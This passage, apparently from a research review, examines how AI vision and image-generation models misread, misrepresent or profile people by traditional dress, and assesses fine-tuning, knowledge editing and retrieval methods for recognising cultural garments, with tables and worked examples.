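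*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined commercial services that analyse faces and label images. The University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that the services used only the categories male and female, and that half of them classified Scheuerman, a man with long hair, as female. The services may have changed a great deal since then.

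Traditional dress could make such errors more common, because a skirt or long robe doesn't indicate the same gender everywhere. Both men and women wear the boubou, a wide robe common in West Africa. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) include the boubou and the dashiki, a loose patterned top, in their lists of both masculine and feminine clothes. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) proposes inferring Africans' gender from their traditional attire on the grounds that African cultures have few or no unisex garments, which these examples make doubtful.

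No published study seems to have measured how often models mistake the gender of people in non-Western dress. The nearest evidence concerns faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that face-recognition systems predicted gender less accurately for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North. Researchers could test the effect of dress directly by photographing the same people in Western clothes and in traditional dress, including men in sarongs and boubous, and counting how often the model's answer changes.

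### Clothing as a misleading clue to location

Clothing can also affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about the person. In November 2026 Niccoli and colleagues tested whether the people in a photograph influence a model's guess about where it was taken. They selected 329 photographs, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image model to insert a person into the foreground. They made 28 versions of each photograph, using seven apparent races, two genders, and clothing that was either unspecified or specified as typical of the group.

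A guess within 2,500 kilometres counted as the right continent. By this measure, the accuracy of GeoCLIP, a model built to find locations, fell from 81.9 percent to 55.3 percent after people were inserted, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 79.3 to 65.3. Across all seven systems, the relative drop ranged from 16 to 47 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to people who don't match the place, but the figures appear to average over everyone inserted, including about one in seven who did match. Three larger models also lost 13 to 16 points.

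An inserted person also hides part of the scene. To allow for this, Niccoli and colleagues covered the person with a black shape and put the same shape on the original photograph. They then divided GeoCLIP's loss of 26.6 points into four parts:

| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The person hides part of the scene | 8.5 |
| The editing changes the background | 0.7 |
| The person's face | 8.4 |
| Everything else about the person, including clothes, skin and pose | 9.0 |

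The split between the last two rows comes from a version with blurred faces, so blurring faces to protect privacy would remove only about half of the influence.

The effect of clothing alone is clearest from comparing people in specified clothes with people whose clothes the researchers did not specify. The table shows the change in continent-level accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the systems.

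| Apparent race of the inserted person | GeoCLIP | GLM-4.1V | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −15.5 | −8.5 | −8.0 |
| East Asian | −10.6 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| Southeast Asian | −9.0 | −9.8 | +0.3 |
| Latino | −5.4 | −7.2 | −1.9 |
| Indian | −3.6 | −3.7 | −1.3 |
| White | −1.6 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Middle Eastern | +0.4 | +0.2 | −2.2 |

With about 650 pictures per group, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the drops for Black and East Asian people are large and appear in all three systems. The true drops may be even larger, because the image model sometimes adds typical clothes when the prompt doesn't mention any.

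The comparison does not show that models treat white people's clothes more fairly, because the "White" list consists of items worn all over the world, such as suits, jeans and trench coats, while the women's "East Asian" list includes kimono, hanbok and hanfu. A fair comparison would show white people in traditional garments such as kilts and dirndls. Niccoli and colleagues generated the lists with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at least one entry is odd: the Southeast Asian men's garments include "puso ng saging", which is Tagalog for banana blossom.

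Clothing can be a reasonable clue to location, since a kimono in an ordinary photograph is evidence that the place is Japan. Niccoli and colleagues inserted people from every group into every region equally often, so the clue carried no information and any model that relied on it lost accuracy. The errors are harder to excuse in scenes with a landmark. When GeoCLIP had correctly identified a scene's region, inserting a person changed its answer to a wrong region 26 percent of the time in scenes with a landmark and 33 percent of the time in scenes without one.

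This test measures errors rather than harm, but the errors could be harmful. A photo archive that used such a model might file a picture of a Nigerian family in London under Lagos because of their clothes. That would treat the family as belonging somewhere else, which resembles what Katzman and colleagues call reifying a group. The test can't show whether models confuse hanbok with kimono, because it assigns both to one East Asian region.

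### When better recognition is the danger

Models that recognise ethnic and religious dress more accurately could also make it easier to profile the people who wear it. Katzman and colleagues warn that tags for social groups can make people more visible and so more vulnerable to violence, surveillance and job loss. Losing a job because of a tag would be an allocative harm, even if the tag was correct.

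High accuracy wouldn't prevent mistakes either. Suppose a camera system looks for a small religious minority by its headgear. Of 100,000 passers-by, 1,000 belong to the minority. The system correctly flags 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

correct flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

wrong flags = 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

About five in six of the people the model flags would not belong to the minority. Improving the model would reduce this share but make it more effective for profiling people who do belong.

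Removing a group's tags protects its members from being singled out but also erases the group from search results and picture descriptions. Katzman and colleagues suggest that whether to remove a tag should depend on what the system is used for. The developers of a social media platform might remove a tag that the developers of a system for blind people would keep.

Preventing general models from recognising headgear would give limited protection against profiling, because someone determined to profile a group could train a small classifier on a few thousand photographs. It would also make the models less useful to museums and to the group itself. But with a general model that recognises headgear, many more people could profile a group, because they wouldn't need to collect photographs or train anything.

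Distinguishing between naming a garment and classifying its wearer is probably more useful. A model can identify a turban without stating that the man wearing it is a Sikh. This doesn't remove the risk, because users can still draw that conclusion themselves. Niccoli and colleagues warn that location models could assist stalking and surveillance, but neither they nor Katzman and colleagues report a case in which clothing recognition led to profiling. As with mislabelling, there is little evidence of harm in use.

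### Generated images

Image generators can also misrepresent dress, although they are not asked to recognise it. In focus groups run by Qadri and colleagues, Bangladeshi participants thought the generated saris had Indian patterns and styling. In the images for the prompt "Political protest in Pakistan", one participant noticed that every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, though many men in Pakistan wear Western clothes.

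Each of those men was dressed plausibly. The pictures were misleading because they showed no other kind of dress, and judging each picture separately would miss this. Researchers would need to generate many pictures from the same prompt and compare the mix of clothes with what people actually wear. Qadri and colleagues, who showed participants only four pictures per prompt, are careful not to present their findings as a systematic evaluation.

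In the redesign task of Hanfu-Bench, GPT-4o described each of 50 traditional outfits and rewrote the description for modern wear. One of three image models then edited the picture to match. Five members of a hanfu club rated the results from 1 to 5. A design succeeded if it scored at least 3 each for being clothing, being suitable for modern daily wear and keeping hanfu elements.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 did best with 42 percent, or 21 of the 50 designs, and Instruct-Pix2Pix did worst with 8 percent, or four designs. Both models date from 2022 or early 2023, so these rates don't describe current image generators. The failures could also have begun with GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o's text changed straight sleeves into wide, flowing ones before the image model ran.

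These rates don't measure misrepresentation either. Stable Diffusion XL, the third model, scored highest for keeping hanfu elements, at about 4.2 out of 5, mainly because it changed so little. A picture that leaves the old outfit almost untouched fails as a modern design but doesn't misrepresent hanfu.

*Synthetic History* looked for anachronisms in generated pictures of the past. It combined 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, with ten periods between the 17th century and the present. Three image models each drew every combination ten times, giving 30,000 pictures. GPT-4o then listed objects that would be out of place, and three vision-language models voted on whether each object was in the picture.

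Stable Diffusion 3 had the most anachronisms, with 20 percent of its 19th-century pictures and 25 percent of its 1930s pictures flagged. Clothing was the most frequent item, although it appeared in only about 2 to 5 percent of the anachronistic pictures. The researchers also calculated a "severity" for each item:

severity = pictures in which the models detect the item / cases in which GPT-4o proposes it

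Headphones and other audio devices had a high severity. They nearly always appeared when GPT-4o predicted them, presumably because "listening to music" suggests headphones regardless of the century. Clothing had a low severity, so its errors were more scattered.

The rates are uncertain because the automatic votes matched human judgments only 75 percent of the time. If people saw an anachronism in a quarter of the pictures, a detector that never reported any would also agree with them 75 percent of the time. The prompts also don't mention a country, so the results don't show how often a generator would put a Ming collar on a Tang robe. Not every anachronism is harmful, either. A 1950s coat in a picture of the 1930s will rarely affect anyone's standing, though it could mislead a pupil.

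The best-known failure of this kind involved people rather than their clothes. In February 2024 Google suspended its AI system Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after users obtained pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The error therefore came from trying to correct another representational harm, the over-representation of white people, rather than from a lack of information about German history. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) is about a related step, in which a system rewrites the user's request before generating the image.

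Historical records settle what is accurate for soldiers of the 1940s, but there is often no single right picture of a present-day culture. Johnson and colleagues argue that depictions of a culture have no definitive ground truth and depend partly on how its members want others to see them. They held workshops in which people from Kerala and two other communities helped write the criteria for judging generated pictures. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) goes further and trains models on each community's ratings.

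A community's preference can conflict with accuracy, for example if its members prefer pictures of festival dress to pictures of the jeans they wear to work. Both projects also use vision-language models for scoring, so recognition errors can carry over into generation. If the scoring model can't distinguish a Kasavu sari from other white saris, it may give full marks to a picture of the wrong garment.

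## Methods tested for reducing the gaps

Researchers have mainly tried fine-tuning and retrieval to make vision-language models better at recognising things specific to a culture. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on extra pictures and text, while retrieval looks up information for each question and leaves the model unchanged. Both have raised scores, mostly for small models, but nobody seems to have tested either on identifying the period clothes come from.

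### Fine-tuning on cultural pictures

In *CultureVLM*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on questions about 19,682 cultural concepts from 188 countries. Traditional clothing was one of the 15 categories. GPT-4o picked the concepts from Wikipedia and wrote the multiple-choice questions, and the pictures came from Google Images. The table shows how often, in percent, each model recognised the concept in a picture.

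| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53.1 | 89.7 |
| Phi-3-vision | 54.9 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 71.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 84.7 | – |

The training data included every concept in the test, though with different pictures. These scores therefore show that a model can learn to recognise a sari from four photographs and some text, but they do not show whether it gets better at recognising garments left out of the training data.

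Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on data from one continent at a time. On Asian concepts, the model trained on Asia scored 88.6 percent, while those trained on Africa, the Americas or Europe scored 73 to 76 percent. Before this training, the model averaged 51 percent across all continents, so well over half of the improvement seems to have carried over to continents absent from the training data.

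I doubt that much of this improvement is cultural knowledge. Pictures from Europe can teach a model how to answer this type of question, and perhaps how GPT-4o tends to word right and wrong options, but not what an Indonesian garment is called. Two other results fit this explanation. Training on only 5 percent of the data gave nearly the same gains, and the improvement averaged just 7 percent on CVQA, a test that other researchers built. The Asian model's lead of 13 to 16 points over those three other models on Asian concepts is probably a better estimate of what the Asian pictures taught.

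In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, turning facts from the database Wikidata into 22 million questions and answers about pictures, covering 42 countries and 39 languages. They used some of these to fine-tune Pangea, a 7B model. Fine-tuning raised its scores on seven tests by an average of 5.0 points, but 15.1 of the 35 points gained in total came from a test of recognising named entities. On the three tests of cultural understanding, the model gained 2.2, 1.6 and 3.6 points.

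Accuracy also rose in 17 languages absent from the new data, by 3.3 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.4 points for Filipino to 11.1 for Scots Gaelic. But the training data may cover the cultures of people who speak these languages. For example, it may well include Indian pictures with questions in Hindi and none in Gujarati.

Nyandwi and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged and trained only the connecting layer and the language model. This training can link a name to something the encoder already represents, but it can't make the encoder represent a feature such as a collar in more detail.

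None of this concerns periods. Ranjan and colleagues, who built TAB-VLM, suggest training objectives for historical reasoning, but these remain untested.

### Correcting one mistake at a time

Knowledge editing is similar to fine-tuning but takes less compute. It makes a small change to a model so that the model correctly names one picture it had got wrong. In their work on CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues tried this on 871 concepts that Qwen3-VL-4B had failed to recognise. After editing with a method called MEND, the model correctly named the picture used for the edit 92 percent of the time and other pictures of the same concept 86 percent of the time.

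But it answered only 12.5 percent of factual questions about the pictured concept, and editing in general hardly changed such answers. If the same held for a mamian skirt, a model would learn to name the skirt but still fail to link it to the Ming dynasty.

Edits also interfere with each other. When Nikandrou and colleagues applied them one after another, accuracy had dropped sharply by the fiftieth edit. A vocabulary of hanfu collars, sleeves, skirts and accessories could easily need more than fifty.

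### Looking up documents

A retrieval system searches a collection for entries that resemble the picture or the question and adds them to the prompt. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RAVENEA*, tested this with Wikipedia articles on 17 models and eight countries. They fine-tuned a CLIP model to find articles that people had judged culturally relevant. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 67.1 to 73.3 percent, but the models differed enormously:

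| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.8 | 69.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 42.6 | 69.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.7 | 50.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6 | 86.1 |

The median gain was 2.9 points, less than half the average. The scores are consistent with a test of 209 questions, which would make GPT-4.1's loss equal to one question. The retriever was trained on the same eight countries, so it is unclear how well it would find articles about other countries.

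Why retrieval helps strong models so little is easier to see with a formula:

accuracy with retrieval = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here *a* is the accuracy without retrieval, *r* is the share of right answers that stay right with retrieval, and *c* is the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) measured both shares for open models on CVQA. With highly relevant passages, models kept 95 to 100 percent of their right answers and corrected 80 to 90 percent of the wrong ones. With the least relevant passages, they kept 40 to 60 percent of the right ones.

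Assume that a model given a relevant passage keeps 97 percent of its right answers and corrects 85 percent of its wrong ones, while a model given an irrelevant passage keeps 50 percent and corrects 10 percent (the 10 percent is a guess). A model that is right half the time without passages would then be right 91 percent of the time with relevant passages and 30 percent with irrelevant ones, so it benefits if more than a third of the passages are relevant. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would rise to 96 percent with relevant passages and fall to 46 percent with irrelevant ones, so 88 percent of the passages would have to be relevant for it to break even. Real large models are less easily misled than this, but Anugraha and colleagues found that they also accept fewer corrections.

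Searching with the picture and question together usually helped the smaller models, but turning the picture into a caption and searching with that text gave worse results than no retrieval at all. Accuracy also fell by as much as 32 points when the researchers translated a helpful passage from English into less widely used languages. A museum with a catalogue in such a language might have to translate the entries before a model could use them.

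*CM2* (Li, Kang and colleagues, August 2026) describes the most elaborate system, which combines the model's own description of the picture, a catalogue of 3,715 entries and a web search. The model rates each source before answering. On 442 expert-checked questions with four options, some about period or region, the system raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 29.4 to 46.8 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 41.6 to 55.2 percent.

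However, GPT-4.1-mini reached 54.3 percent without any retrieval, by answering each question five times and taking the most common answer. The full system with retrieval answered only four more of the 442 questions correctly. Weaker models gained more from it, 5 to 11 points over the same kind of voting. There is no separate score for the period questions. The three sources of evidence disagreed on more than half of the questions in the two models checked, so a system for clothing can't simply trust the evidence it finds.

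### A worked example with a lookalike

Suppose a visitor photographs a woman in a red mamian skirt outside a palace, and asks what the skirt is and which period its style belongs to. The system embeds the photograph and the question and compares them with every catalogue entry. CM2 ranks entries by this formula:

similarity = 0.5 × image similarity + 0.5 × text similarity

With made-up numbers, the nearest entries might be:

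| Catalogue entry | Image | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanbok with a red skirt, worn outside a palace | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Blue mamian skirt, laid flat in a museum | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Hakama, pleated Japanese trousers that can look like a skirt | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The hanbok ranks first because the embedding covers the whole picture, so the match depends on the colour, the woman and the palace as well as the cut. The system then builds a prompt from the photograph, the question and the top entry's description, which mentions a full skirt from Korea. The model detects a full skirt in the photograph and outputs "a hanbok skirt from Joseon Korea". Both the culture and the garment are wrong, although the correct entry was second on the list.

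Cropping the photograph to the skirt before searching could help by removing the palace. This might raise the mamian skirt's image similarity to 0.74 and lower the hanbok's to 0.66. The combined scores would then be 0.64 for the mamian skirt and 0.58 for the hanbok, correctly ranking the mamian skirt above the hanbok. It could also help to include all three entries in the prompt, each with the detail that sets it apart, such as the flat front panel. A good answer would be "a mamian skirt, best known from the Ming but also worn under the Qing".

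Adding a description of an object to the prompt helps only if the model compares the details with the picture instead of relying on the text. In the CROPE test, models judged whether a picture showed a named object or a lookalike. Nikandrou and colleagues found that adding a description of the named object made every open model answer "yes" more often. A description of a hanbok may likewise lead a model to misidentify a similar garment as one.

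A search returns the nearest catalogue entries even when none of them is right. Retrieval can therefore identify a garment absent from the model's training data only if someone has added it to the catalogue, though adding an entry is much quicker than retraining a model. Lee and colleagues proposed retrieval for hanbok in their position paper, but that design is untested.

### The Indonesian clothing captioner

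*Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage*, from June 2026, reports the most relevant experiment on clothing. Its dataset has 3,800 pictures of traditional Indonesian dress, 100 for each of 38 provinces, with captions by experts including anthropologists and textile scholars. The researchers used 24 provinces for training and six for validation, and held back eight, including Aceh, for the test.

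The model is small and fairly old-fashioned. A frozen CLIP encoder embeds the photograph, and the system finds the five most similar captions from the training provinces. The language model BERT encodes those captions, and the system averages the encodings and adds the image's embedding. An LSTM (a type of neural network that predates today's language models) then uses the result to write a new caption word by word.

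The researchers scored the captions in three ways. CLIPScore is the similarity between picture and caption according to CLIP. BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words shared with the expert's caption, and METEOR matches words more flexibly. These are the results for the eight held-back provinces:

| System | CLIPScore | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP baseline | 0.802 | 0.282 | 0.127 |
| BLIP | 0.773 | 0.210 | 0.288 |
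| InstructBLIP | 0.837 | 0.235 | 0.441 |
| GIT | 0.693 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| New model without retrieval | 0.821 | 0.274 | 0.392 |
| Nearest training caption, copied | 0.810 | 0.319 | 0.420 |
| New model with retrieval | 0.854 | 0.334 | 0.486 |

The first four systems date from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers did not train them on Indonesian dress, which they acknowledge makes the comparison uneven. The comparison also does not show how well current models would do, and these might name many of the garments without help.

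The copied captions in the table come from other provinces, so they always describe the wrong province's dress, yet they score higher than all four older systems on BLEU-4. Captions evidently score well for matching the style of the experts' captions and lose little for describing the wrong culture. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a captioner describes the dress of a particular culture.

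Human ratings are better evidence. Two textile researchers, a museum archivist and two graduate researchers rated captions for 80 pictures from the held-back provinces, without knowing which system had produced them. The new model averaged 4.4 out of 5 for cultural accuracy, compared with 3.6 for InstructBLIP and 3.1 for BLIP.

The researchers' explanation of the Acehnese example is harder to accept. For a wedding couple, the model named the groom's outfit (*Linto Baro*), his headdress (*Meukutop*) and the bride's *Suntiang Aceh*. The researchers credit captions from culturally related provinces, but a caption from Riau or Bali is unlikely to mention Linto Baro, and a model can't infer the name Meukutop from a hat's appearance. The model's caption also describes the bride's kebaya as violet, as the expert's does, whereas three of the older systems described the couple's clothes as red.

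The simplest explanation is that Acehnese captions got into the training data or the retrieval collection by mistake. The researchers tracked where such terms occur in the three parts of the dataset, but they don't report the results. The list of provinces also includes "South Central Java" and "North East Kalimantan", which aren't provinces, and omits West Sumatra, where *suntiang* is the usual word for a bride's headdress. Until someone searches the training captions for "Meukutop", this example is weak evidence that the method works for a province absent from its data.

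### What expert labels add

The captioner needed 3,800 expert captions. If each took five minutes, which is a guess, one person would need about 317 hours to write them, or eight weeks of full-time work. That is a modest amount of work for a national museum, but it would be a lot for a hanfu club.

For RAVENEA, people judged 18,680 pairs of pictures and articles for relevance, which would take about 311 hours at a minute each. Training CLIP on these judgements raised the share of searches with a relevant article in first place from 61 to 72 percent. But most of the improvement that retrieval made to the models' answers came without this training. The models answered 71.9 percent of questions correctly with the original CLIP and 73.3 percent with the trained version, a difference of about three questions in 209.

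Automatic labels are also quite accurate for well-documented things. Liu and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's output, and 98.6 percent of the recognition questions had a correct answer. However, the ten checkers, who were hired through a contractor, used search engines, so they could confirm that a name appears online but not that local people use it.

Paying experts is probably worthwhile for details the web covers poorly, such as collar names, regional variants and dynasties. Even then, it seems better to pay first for a few hundred labelled garments, for use in a test and a retrieval catalogue, than for millions of training questions, because the first examples of a rare garment probably help the most.

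Researchers don't know whether labels from community members make better training data than labels from outsiders. For CROPE, Nikandrou and colleagues recruited annotators whose main language matched the origin of each concept, but they used the labels to test models rather than train them. Researchers could have community members and outsiders label the same 500 photographs, train a model on each set of labels, and compare the models on garments on which the two groups agree and disagree.

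### Answers that state uncertainty

If a photograph fits both the Ming and the Qing, "Ming or Qing" is a better answer than "Ming", but an accuracy score gives a model no reason to prefer it. The Brier score does. The model gives each period a probability p, and o is 1 for the right period and 0 for the others:

Brier score = Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose ten skirts look alike, and seven are Ming and three are Qing. A model that answers "Ming" with complete certainty every time scores 0 on seven skirts and 2 on three, an average of 0.60. A model that answers "70 percent Ming, 30 percent Qing" averages 0.42, although both models have an accuracy of 70 percent. If models answer with a range of years instead, the score also has to penalise wide ranges. Otherwise, "221 BC to 1912" would be right for nearly every outfit.

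This is also untested on dress. Existing tests remove the cases where doubt is appropriate. Zhou and colleagues left out features that their annotators marked "unsure", and CROPE dropped questions when at least two of three annotators weren't sure. Putting those pictures back and checking whether models express doubt about them would take little work.

### Judgement by members of the culture

Automatic scores do not reliably match people's judgements of captions. For RAVENEA, four researchers picked the most accurate captions from those written by 14 models. Four standard measures, including CLIPScore, had no significant correlation with their choices. A new measure, RegionScore, had a rank correlation of 0.44. But it only checks whether the caption contains the country's name or a word such as "Korean", so "a Korean woman in a kimono" would get full marks for a photo of a woman in traditional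 Korean dress.

Members of a culture could judge separately whether a caption names the garment correctly and whether they would accept the caption in a museum. A caption can pass either test and fail the other, so each needs its own score.

The Indonesian study comes closest to this, but it gives its raters' professions without their home provinces. An archivist from Java may be an expert on Acehnese dress mainly through books, without being Acehnese.
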